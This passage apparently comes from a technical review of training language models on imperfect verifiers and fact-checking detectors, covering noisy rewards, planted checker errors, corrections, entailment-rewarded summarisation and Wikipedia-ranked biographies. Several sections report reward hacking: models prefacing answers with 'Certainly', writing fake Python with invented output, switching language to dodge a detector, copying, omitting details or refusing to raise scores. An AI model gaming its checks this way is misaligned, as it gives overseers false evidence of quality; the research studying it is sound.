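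How noise enters also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained on code and flipped all the verdicts in up to 15% of answer groups. The best validation score stayed within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping the verdicts on only 10% of individual answers lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri and colleagues (2025) found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They used a KL penalty and a fixed training budget, and left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so the set-up probably caused some of the loss.

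### Planted systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to an accurate checker. The models' task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 questions per step and four answers per question. They then tested each model on 500 new questions.

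| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B correct | OLMo3-7B correct |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
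| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo ended well below the run without label errors when half of its correct answers were rejected. Systematic false rejections also delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the formatting that triggered them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

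Systematic false acceptances were much more harmful. The checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. All the answers in a group then got the same score, so GRPO had no differences to reinforce and accuracy levelled off. Under the "Certainly" checker, the models opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, so accuracy also levelled off.

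The "python" checker made training collapse. Early in training, when most answers fail, any answer containing "python" scores above its group's average, whether or not the sum is right. These answers became more common, and in them the models wrote Python-like code and made up its output. The checker accepts every correct answer, so $t=1$ and $J$ is never negative. Random errors could therefore at worst have stalled learning. Training collapsed because the wrongly accepted answers shared a way of answering that produces wrong sums.

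To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues calculate a "conditional advantage". An accurate checker scores the untrained model's answers, GRPO's formula standardises the scores within each group, and the average over answers containing the trigger is the conditional advantage. A positive value means that those answers are more accurate than the rest. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word triggers, including these four:

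| Trigger phrase | Share of initial answers | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Common triggers that accompanied worse answers led to collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt. Rarer triggers that accompanied worse answers did little harm, because the model didn't produce them often enough for training to reinforce them. Triggers that accompanied better answers spread during training and made accuracy level off.

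The checker's overall error rate predicted training results poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses it accepted by allowing errors in only one direction. The checker then made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. Accepting errors in only one direction probably pushed the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

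How reliably a trigger works matters more. When "python" led to acceptance 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. The effect also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python", so that trigger did not harm it, but accepting near misses made it collapse at every threshold except the strictest. The main pattern held for three random seeds and for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

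### Systematic errors in real checkers

Planted triggers are designed to be easy to exploit, but some real errors are harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) used the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Each task has only about three tests, so some wrong programs pass every time. Zhang trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on these tests and another on a stricter set with about 105 tests per task. The runs covered 250 tasks, five seeds and 400 steps.

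The weaker tests raised the training score by 8.4 points, but on new tasks graded with the stricter tests, the two models differed by only 0.2 points. False acceptances did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. This is probably because each gap in the tests was specific to one task, so the model could not learn a habit that worked across tasks. The models were small and the runs short, but the results clearly show that a training score can overstate improvement without the model being damaged.

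Language-model judges have more general weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that readily accepted phrases that sound like the start of an argument. After a model was trained on its verdicts, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a third study, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the trained model worse, while those with at least 92% improved it. If right and wrong answers were equally common, 81% accuracy would mean a $J$ of 0.62, so a clearly positive $J$ does not guarantee improvement when a judge's errors are systematic.

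Labels can also contain the same mistakes as the model being trained. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct reference answers in mathematics with wrong answers that a model had generated. Replacing 10% of them lowered the average score over five benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training a model on labels from a detector that makes the same factual errors as the model.

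### Correcting for known error rates

If the errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can undo the shrinkage. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces each verdict $v$, which is 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, with

$$\hat v=\frac{v-f}{t-f}.$$

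For the detector with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$, an accepted claim counts as 1.17 and a rejected claim as −0.5. True claims then average $0.9\times1.17-0.1\times0.5=1$, and false claims average 0. However, dividing by a small $J$ magnifies chance variation, and performance falls if the estimated error rates are too high.

This correction cannot fix wrongly ordered preference pairs, because it stretches every score in the same way and so never changes which of two answers scores higher. In the example with 16 and 12 true claims, it restores the gap to 0.20 but also raises the standard deviation from 0.112 to 0.187, so 14% of the pairs are still in the wrong order. GRPO's standardisation would also cancel the correction, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected values in place of the standardised scores.

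The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate, $1-t$. It gives accepted answers a weight of $1-t$ and rejected ones a weight of $-t$, which are 0.1 and −0.9 in the example. Correct answers then have an average weight of $0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$. Wrong answers have an average weight of $0.3\times0.1-0.7\times0.9=-0.6$, or $-J$, so training makes them less likely, which makes correct answers more likely.

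Cai and colleagues estimate the false rejection rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker, a small language model called TinyV. The share that TinyV overturns indicates how many correct answers the main checker wrongly rejects. They compared this method with simpler rewards on four models and six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

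| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Rule-based, with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

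The forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker. Using the second checker only to overturn rejections helped one model slightly and hurt the other three. Another study in the review by Gupta and Joshi found that the same second checker added 2.6 to 2.8 points when used this way, so the evidence for this use is mixed. El Mansouri and colleagues instead estimated error rates from a small labelled set and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

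Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depend on the answer's format. Their checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. It always gave the same verdict on the same answer. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though $J$ was positive for every format. The backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, so a correction can work when the errors are not purely random. However, correction failed on the wrong reference answers used by Zhu and Kang, even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger.

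Preventing those errors requires a better checker. In one study, researchers found strings that fooled a judge and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight of the collapses that false acceptances had caused, but a new search found other strings that fooled the fine-tuned judge 9% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried using an error-free checker for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for every second step.

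### What carries over to factual text

None of the training runs above used open-ended factual text. The algebra still applies, because it depends only on how often a detector accepts true and false claims. The assumption that errors are independent is less likely to hold for text. If a detector checks every claim in a biography against the same incomplete page, its mistakes will cluster, and they will average out less over longer answers than the calculation suggests.

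The difference between random and systematic errors should also carry over. The most worrying false acceptances are those that a model can trigger on almost any prompt and already triggers fairly often. Ramprasad and Wallace found such a weakness in some summary metrics, whose scores they raised by adding phrases with no content. Training on a fixed set of preference pairs gives the model less room to discover new triggers than online training does, but the model can still learn any that are common in the pairs.

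The specific tolerances, such as 40% flipped rewards, don't generalize. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and Qwen's results on mathematics can be misleading. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark's problems.

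The nearest evidence from open-ended text comes from medical answers that a judge scored against a list of criteria. During training with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a checker's error rates on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training. For factual text, measuring those error rates requires human labels. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, checking 100 biographies before training and 100 after would cost $800.

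## Summaries trained on entailment checks

Summarisation researchers began training on detector verdicts early, because a faithful summary must follow from its source and entailment models could already test that. They also had a reason to distrust their training data. XSum, a widely used dataset of about 200,000 BBC news articles, uses each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model trained on XSum learns to add details of its own. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, cite an estimate that 75% of these reference summaries contain unsupported details.

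### Leaving unsupported words out of the loss

Goyal and Durrett used a detector to find the unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries, then trained a summariser to ignore them. Their detector, Dependency Arc Entailment (DAE), checks each grammatical link between two words of the summary against the article. In one example, the article mentions seven games, so the link between "seven" and "games" passes, but a link meaning that the games were arrested fails. A word counts as unsupported if any of its links fails.

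The detector was trained on 2,000 summaries in which people had highlighted the unsupported words. It reached 78.7% accuracy on 500 other summaries, where guessing would score 50%. The version that labelled the training data caught 84% of unsupported words, but 38% of the words it flagged were supported. Goyal and Durrett chose this version based on its test results, so these word-level figures are probably a little optimistic.

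Ordinary training maximises the log-probability of every word in the reference summary. Goyal and Durrett added a mask $M_i$, which is 1 if the detector accepts word $i$ and 0 if it flags it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{|S|} M_i\,\log p(S_i\mid D,\,S_{1:i-1})$$

Here $D$ is the article and $S_i$ is the $i$-th word of the summary $S$. The loss leaves out flagged words, but they remain in the context used to predict later words. Detector errors do limited damage under this loss because an unsupported word the detector misses has the same effect as in ordinary training, and a wrongly flagged word only removes a little training data.

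Goyal and Durrett applied this method to BART, a summarisation model, using 50,000 training examples. On about 11,000 test articles, the share of words that DAE flagged fell from 32.2% to 23.7%, and the share of flagged sentences fell from 74.0% to 61.4%. These figures are weak evidence on their own because the same detector had labelled the training data. They also asked seven people to judge each model's summaries of 50 articles, and the average share of "factual" judgements rose from 37.4% to 46.5%. Loss truncation, which uses no detector and drops the training examples that the model predicts least well, reached 39.1%. Fifty articles is a small sample, but both the human ratings and the detector results improved.

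### Entailment as a reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, moved from correcting the training data to scoring the model's own summaries. Their detector was an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on ANLI, a general entailment dataset with no particular connection to summaries. It read the article $x$ and the finished summary $y$ and estimated the probability that the article entails the summary. The summariser was another T5 model of the same size, already fine-tuned on XSum. Online reinforcement learning then maximised, for each summary,

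$$(1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)\;+\;\alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

Averaged over the model's summaries, the second term is a KL penalty with weight $\alpha$. This training needs articles but no reference summaries.

For comparison, Roit and colleagues also used the detector to filter the XSum training set, keeping 60% of it. Three raters then judged each of 100 summaries per model on whether the article supported it, whether it captured the main idea and whether it was concise.

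| Model | Passes the detector | People judge it supported | Captures main idea | Concise | Average length | Words found in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Filtered training data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 | 69.2% |
| Reward, $\alpha=0.2$ | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| Reward, $\alpha=0.1$ | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 | 75.0% |
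| XSum reference summaries | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | – | – |

The filter's 4-point gain in the human ratings is within the margin of error of about 5 points, while the reward with the weaker penalty doubled the share of supported summaries. A second automatic metric, which compares answers to questions about the two texts, also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8. The two reward settings differ in sampling temperature as well as $\alpha$, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. In a separate comparison, a weaker penalty gave higher entailment scores, shorter summaries and less word overlap with the references. The lower overlap matters little because raters found the references less faithful than any model's output.

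People were much stricter than the detector. Assuming the detector accepted every summary that people judged supported, 27% of summaries were supported before the reward training, 37% were unsupported but passed, and 36% were unsupported and flagged. After training with $\alpha=0.1$, the shares were 57%, 38% and 5%. Training removed most of the errors that the detector could detect, while the errors it missed stayed about as common. The detector's false acceptance rate on the model's own summaries would have risen from about 50% to 88%, but only because most of the detectable errors were gone. These estimates are approximate because they combine 100 rated summaries with a pass rate from the whole test set, but they fit the statement by Roit and colleagues that training cannot fix errors the reward does not detect.

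Roit and colleagues also examined the errors that remained. A majority of raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries, and 28 of those had small additions such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. The detector had passed most of these additions. They suspect that it relied on information from its training instead of the article, a weakness that Ramprasad and Wallace later found in a prompted judge.

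Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, mostly from fail to pass. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as the offence for which two people were arrested. In 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader, saying, for example, that astronauts "returned to Earth" rather than "landed in Florida". In 16 the main claim had changed. Part of the gain therefore came from omission, although raters found the shorter summaries better at conveying the main idea.

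The smallest summariser, with 220 million parameters, learned to write summaries half as long as the reference summaries when trained with $\alpha=0.2$ and the same settings as the larger models. Summaries from the 770-million and 11-billion-parameter models changed length only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger reference model is better at penalising uninformative summaries, but they tested only one family of models.

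Summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset had less room to improve. The share that passed the detector rose from 94.1% to 99.4%, and average length fell by about one word. A model that OpenAI researchers trained on human preferences between summaries scored 94.6% on the same test, so rewarding general quality had improved entailment only slightly.

### Copying passes the check

A sentence copied word for word from an article follows from that article, even if it misses the main point. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much copying raises faithfulness without any training aimed at faithfulness. They sorted the training examples in Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, into four groups by the share of headline words that appear in the source, then fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group. The model trained on the group with the least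 copying took 50% of its output words from the source, and human judges rated its outputs faithful 72% of the time. For the model trained on the group with the most copying, these figures were 87% and 89%.

These four models give a baseline for judging other methods, because a method that teaches better summarising should be more faithful than a model that copies equally often. Ladhak and colleagues retrained BART with Goyal and Durrett's masked loss. On Gigaword, faithfulness rose from 83.3% to 86.3%, and the share of words found in the source rose from 76.1% to 78.2%. A straight line between the nearest two of the four models gives about 87.5% faithfulness at that level of copying, so the masked model did slightly worse than copying alone would predict. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that such methods improve faithfulness mainly by increasing copying. There is some doubt about this, because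 BART without the mask was almost 4 points below the line, and the line predicts a rise of only about 0.4 points from the extra copying, compared with the actual 3. But each figure comes from 200 articles, so a difference of 3 points could be due to chance.

After the reward training by Roit and colleagues, more of the words in the summaries came from the article, but the model did not copy wholesale. The average copied stretch stayed at about one word. Roit and colleagues attribute the extra overlap to the loss of invented details, which tend to use words that are not in the article. The KL penalty discouraged copying long passages because the reference model rarely did so.

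Copying became a serious problem in longer answers. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, which is not summarisation but uses the same kind of check. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker found supported. If a share $\rho$ of the sentences is copied, and the checker supports copied sentences at rate $s_c$ and the model's own at rate $s_a$, the reward is

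$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

Human annotators who labeled an existing set of model answers found that 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others were unsupported. At those rates, raising the copied share from 40% to 70% adds about 3 points to the reward, even if the model's own sentences become no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO, with GRPO plus one of two penalties, and with DPO. The last column of the table shows how often answers contained the expected short answers.

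| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% | 41.8% |

The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier, with more sentences such as "The song was released", which the checker would accept given only the question. Penalising copying directly made the model decline most questions. When Pham and colleagues used only pairs whose two answers copied about equally, DPO still increased copying, but by less (to 44.9%).

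Their own remedy rewards a sentence only if the model did not copy it, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. Training compares each sentence with all the others sampled for that question, whereas ordinary GRPO gives a copied sentence the score of its whole answer and so reinforces it when the answer is good. Across four models and five datasets, the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by a median of 46%. These figures come from checkers not used in training, and human annotators confirmed the fall in errors. Two language-model judges rated the complete answers about equal to the base model's. A later section describes other rewards, which add a term for how much an answer covers.

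### Labels known by construction

Training labels don't have to come from a detector. If someone inserts an error into a good summary, the error's position is known. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) build their method, TOPL, on this idea in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*. They use FAVA, a dataset from Mishra and colleagues of model-written texts with inserted errors that imitate typical hallucinations. Changing "November" to "October" in a summary, for example, gives "October" the label 0, while the unchanged words around it keep the label 1. The training set has 2.9 million labelled tokens (words or parts of words), a third of which are errors.

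These labels are cleaner than a detector's, but not perfect. A label of 1 means that a token agrees with the original summary, so any hallucination already in that summary is marked as correct.

TOPL does not train the model to write these summaries. It trains the model to classify their tokens. A small added layer reads the model's activations at each token $t_k$ and outputs $p_k$, the probability that the token is correct given the document and the summary so far. With $z_k$ as the label, training minimises

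$$-\sum_k \big[z_k\log p_k+(1-z_k)\log(1-p_k)\big].$$

During this training, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues freeze the original weights and train only the added classifying layer and a small update to the weights. The update uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model with little computing power. They then discard the classifying layer, merge the update into the model and use the merged model to write summaries as usual.

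It is not obvious why learning to spot errors should make a model write fewer of them. The explanation that Huang, Carvalho and colleagues propose starts from the form of the update. It adds to each layer's output a term proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} v_i\,(c_i^\top h),$$

where $h$ is the layer's input. Each $c_i$ measures how strongly a certain pattern is present in $h$, and $v_i$ is the direction in which the output then shifts. In their account, the $c_i$ learn to recognise signs of an error and the $v_i$ push the model away from it. The patterns in TOPL's update did separate correct from incorrect tokens better than those from supervised fine-tuning, with a score of 0.75 against 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Strengthening the shift raised factuality up to a point, and reversing it lowered factuality. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues do not claim that the better separation causes the better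 summaries.

The researchers compared TOPL with six other ways of using the same data. Supervised fine-tuning trains on the good summaries, and DPO trains on pairs of good and corrupted ones. Token-level DPO (TDPO) applies DPO to individual tokens, and unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens marked as errors. TLDR trains a similar token classifier but updates all the layers. SOPL classifies the whole summary instead of its tokens. To test performance on text unlike the training data (distribution shift), the researchers took documents from 11 other summarisation datasets. The checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored each sentence of the new summaries from 0 to 1.

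| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| TLDR | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.833 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| DPO | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
| SOPL | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.816 |
| TDPO | 0.806 | 0.854 | 0.789 |

TOPL has the best average, about 0.012 above TLDR. SOPL's lower scores indicate that labelling individual tokens matters. TOPL's lead is smaller on text similar to its training data. On held-out FAVA examples, it came first on Qwen, second to TLDR on Llama, and behind DPO, supervised fine-tuning and two other methods on Gemma.

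Huang, Carvalho and colleagues also replaced the labels with random ones. Llama and Gemma then did much worse, as expected if the useful information is in the labels. Qwen still improved on its untrained version, so part of its gain doesn't depend on correct labels. Random rewards have also raised Qwen models' scores in mathematics.

On Gemma, TOPL's summaries scored higher than those from supervised fine-tuning despite being slightly longer (4.6 sentences against 4.5), so shorter summaries don't explain the results. Copying might explain some of them, because Pham and colleagues found that this type of checker passes copied sentences more often than rewritten ones. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues report neither a measure of copying nor human ratings. Until someone measures copying in TOPL's summaries, its lead of one or two points is only modest evidence of better summarising.

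### Real errors or inserted ones

Inserted errors help only if they resemble the mistakes a model makes, and Goyal and Durrett found a large mismatch between the two. They trained some detectors on errors made by rules that swapped names, numbers and pronouns or negated sentences, and others on low-ranked outputs of a paraphrasing model. Both did very well on new examples of the errors they were trained on. On real XSum summaries they scored between 51% and 54%, barely better than guessing, while training on 2,000 human-labelled summaries gave a score of 78.7%.

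Models make different errors on different data. About 60% of BART's errors on XSum added information that was not in the article, and artificial errors made by swapping names imitate these poorly. On CNN/Daily Mail, where reference summaries stay close to the article, only 14% of the model summaries contained an error, and most of those errors misstated how facts in the article were related. Labels on real errors also transfer poorly between datasets. The detector that did best on XSum scored only 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, while detectors trained on artificial errors reached 64% to 77% there.

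This evidence is about detectors from 2021 and mostly mechanical edits. The errors inserted in FAVA are more varied, and TOPL's scores on 11 unfamiliar datasets suggest that some of what it learned is useful on new data.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, instead use a detector to label real errors. Four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, wrote about 112,000 summaries of news and dialogue, and GPT-4o marked the passages that the source did not support. Usually only a small part of a bad summary was wrong. For example, GPT-4o found errors in 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, and it marked only 8% of the tokens in those summaries. A label for the whole summary would have counted the other 92% as bad too.

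In unlikelihood training, the most effective of the three methods that Huang, Yan and colleagues tried, the model learns to reproduce the summaries that have no marked passages. For each marked token $x$ in the other summaries, it minimises $-\log(1-p(x))$, which lowers the probability of that token. A false rejection therefore does more harm than under Goyal and Durrett's mask, because the model learns to avoid a supported word that the mask would only skip. All three methods improved faithfulness, but the grading used automatic metrics, one of which also runs on GPT-4o and could share the labels' mistakes.

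TOPL's objective could use either kind of label, since it needs only a 0 or 1 for each token. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues also used it to train a machine translation model, with existing word-level quality annotations of translations instead of inserted errors. On new text, that model scored 0.930 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.919 for supervised fine-tuning. Neither group compared the two kinds of label directly for summaries, by training one model on GPT-4o's marks and a copy of it on inserted errors, then having people rate both models' summaries.

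## Biographies and medical answers ranked by a Wikipedia fact-checker

Tian and colleagues established this approach with an experiment that checked biographies against Wikipedia, because a biography that a model writes from memory has no source text to check it against. Their method, FactTune-FS, ranks a model's answers by FActScore and trains on the ranking with DPO.

### Training on ranked answers

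GPT-3.5 wrote prompts asking for short biographies of 355 well-known people. It also wrote six questions about each of 200 common medical conditions, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are. Llama-1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, wrote ten biographies of each person and six answers to each medical question. To score these, GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a copy of Llama-1-7B, fine-tuned for fact-checking, judged them. Tian and colleagues set aside 59 people and 50 conditions for testing.

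Pairing the answers to each training prompt gave up to 13,320 pairs of biographies and 13,500 pairs of medical answers. The two answers in a pair did not need a minimum gap between their scores, so many of the labels were probably unreliable.

Supervised fine-tuning on all the sampled answers, good and bad, first taught the model the format, and DPO then trained it on the pairs. Comparing the model before and after DPO therefore shows the effect of the ranking. The next table makes this comparison for Llama-2-7B, using average claims per answer. The 2024 rows come from the conference version of the paper, for which Tian and colleagues enlarged the test sets to 125 people and 100 conditions.

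| Task | Version | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 2023 | 12.19 → 17.06 | 5.19 → 2.00 | 70.1% → 89.5% |
| Biographies | 2024 | 13.47 → 19.32 | 6.49 → 2.76 | 68.7% → 88.0% |
| Medical answers | 2023 | 11.75 → 12.53 | 6.75 → 3.47 | 63.5% → 78.3% |
| Medical answers | 2024 | 10.68 → 13.29 | 6.22 → 2.97 | 62.7% → 80.9% |

In the 2023 results, biographies contained 40% more true claims and 61% fewer false ones after fine-tuning, so the model did not gain accuracy by writing less. The people in the test set did not appear in the training set, so the model must have learned the extra facts about them before fine-tuning. DPO apparently made it more likely to write claims it could get right.

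The gains for Llama-1-7B varied more between the two versions of the paper. On biographies, the gain fell from 24.4 points in the 2023 version to 11.6 in the 2024 version, because the model started from 69.6% instead of 56.8%. On medical answers, the gain grew from 7.7 points to 14.6. Accuracy rose for both models on both tasks in both versions, but the size of the rise depends on the sample. Tian and colleagues also trained Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences. Its gains in the 2023 version were smaller, with accuracy rising from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical answers.

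### What human raters found

Because the same kind of detector ranked the training pairs and produced all of these scores, Tian and colleagues also hired human raters through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each rater received a prompt, an answer and the title of the relevant Wikipedia article, then counted the facts in the answer and the errors among them. The raters checked 25 answers from Llama-1-7B before DPO and 25 after, apparently for each task.

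| Task | Graded by | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies | Detector | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| Medical answers | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| Medical answers | Detector | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

The detector and human evaluators measured nearly the same gain on biographies. On medical answers, the detector measured a gain 9.6 points larger than humans did, which is about 50% larger.

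These scores differ from the main results because they cover the older model and only a small sample of its answers. The sample matters most for the medical task, where the detector measured a gain of 7.7 points for Llama-1-7B on the whole 2023 test set, less than a third of the gain it measured on the 25 sampled answers. The 17.6-point gain that human raters measured is therefore probably too high as well. The 2024 version repeats the human scores although its other results are new, so the raters probably judged the earlier models.

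The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If accuracy varied by 20 percentage points from one answer to the next, the margin of error on each gain would be about 11 points, and both gains measured by human evaluation are well above that.

The mismatch on medical answers is harder to explain. A detector with fixed error rates multiplies the true gain by $J$, which is at most 1, so the measured gain should never exceed the true one. This detector's error rates may have changed during training. Before DPO, it scored the medical answers 12.8 points lower than the human raters did, but afterwards only 3.2 points lower. It may have rejected many true claims at first, and the model may then have learned to write claims that are easier to find in Wikipedia. That would raise the scores the detector gives without making the answers more accurate.

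People and the detector may also have applied different standards. FActScore rejects claims that Wikipedia omits, but a rater asked to count errors might accept them. In the main medical results, a claim also had to be relevant to the question to count as correct, whereas the raters only counted facts and errors. Twenty-five answers per model are too few to separate these explanations.

Despite the close match on biographies, the detector also seems to have missed a larger share of the false claims after DPO. People judged 41.8% of the claims false before training and 15.4% afterwards, while the detector flagged 33.1% and 7.9%. If both counted the same claims, the detector missed at least 21% of the false claims before training and at least 49% afterwards. Training Roit and colleagues' summariser likewise removed mostly the errors that its detector could find. The biographies did become much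 more accurate, but the detector score of 92.1% overstates how accurate they were.

Tian and colleagues also had GPT-4 count the errors. Its average counts closely tracked the detector's across the two tasks and three versions of the model, which supports the ranking of the models but not the exact size of the gains. The human raters used the same Wikipedia articles as the detector, so they could check whether its labels matched the articles but not whether a claim missing from them was true.

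### Drier answers about well-documented subjects

DPO also changed how the models wrote. Tian and colleagues noticed simpler, more direct sentences and less storytelling, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. For example, the biography of the businessman Mukesh Ambani written after DPO corrects his birthplace from Mumbai to Aden, but states his net worth before mentioning his birth. GPT-4 rated the trained model as less conversational on 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 answers and 65.6% of 32 Llama-2 answers. In the 2024 version of the paper, GPT-4 judged FactTune-FS more fluent than the model before DPO on only 33% of 100 samples. It judged models trained on their own confidence, which the next section covers, more fluent in 75% to 80% of the same comparisons.

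The trained Llama-1 still made some errors. Its sample biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig gives the right birthplace and birth year but states that she received a Best Actress nomination for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in.

The tests were also narrow. Every subject had a Wikipedia page, because the detector needed one, and no model had more than 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote only short biographies or only short medical answers. In the 2024 version, Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat on one task and tested it on the other, which produced between a third and a half of the gain from training and testing on the same task. Accuracy on biographies rose from 77.4% to 79.6%, compared with 82.1% for the model trained on biographies. Accuracy on medical answers rose from 61.9% to 63.5%, compared with 66.7% for the model trained on medical answers.

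### When better answers make worse training data

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to extend the idea to the varied requests that chatbots receive. They first repeated it with Llama-2-7B on biographies, using 500 biography subjects for training and 183 for testing. DPO on the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised the share of supported claims from 37.9% to 41.6%. True claims per biography rose from 13.4 to 15.4, and false ones fell from 21.8 to 20.7.

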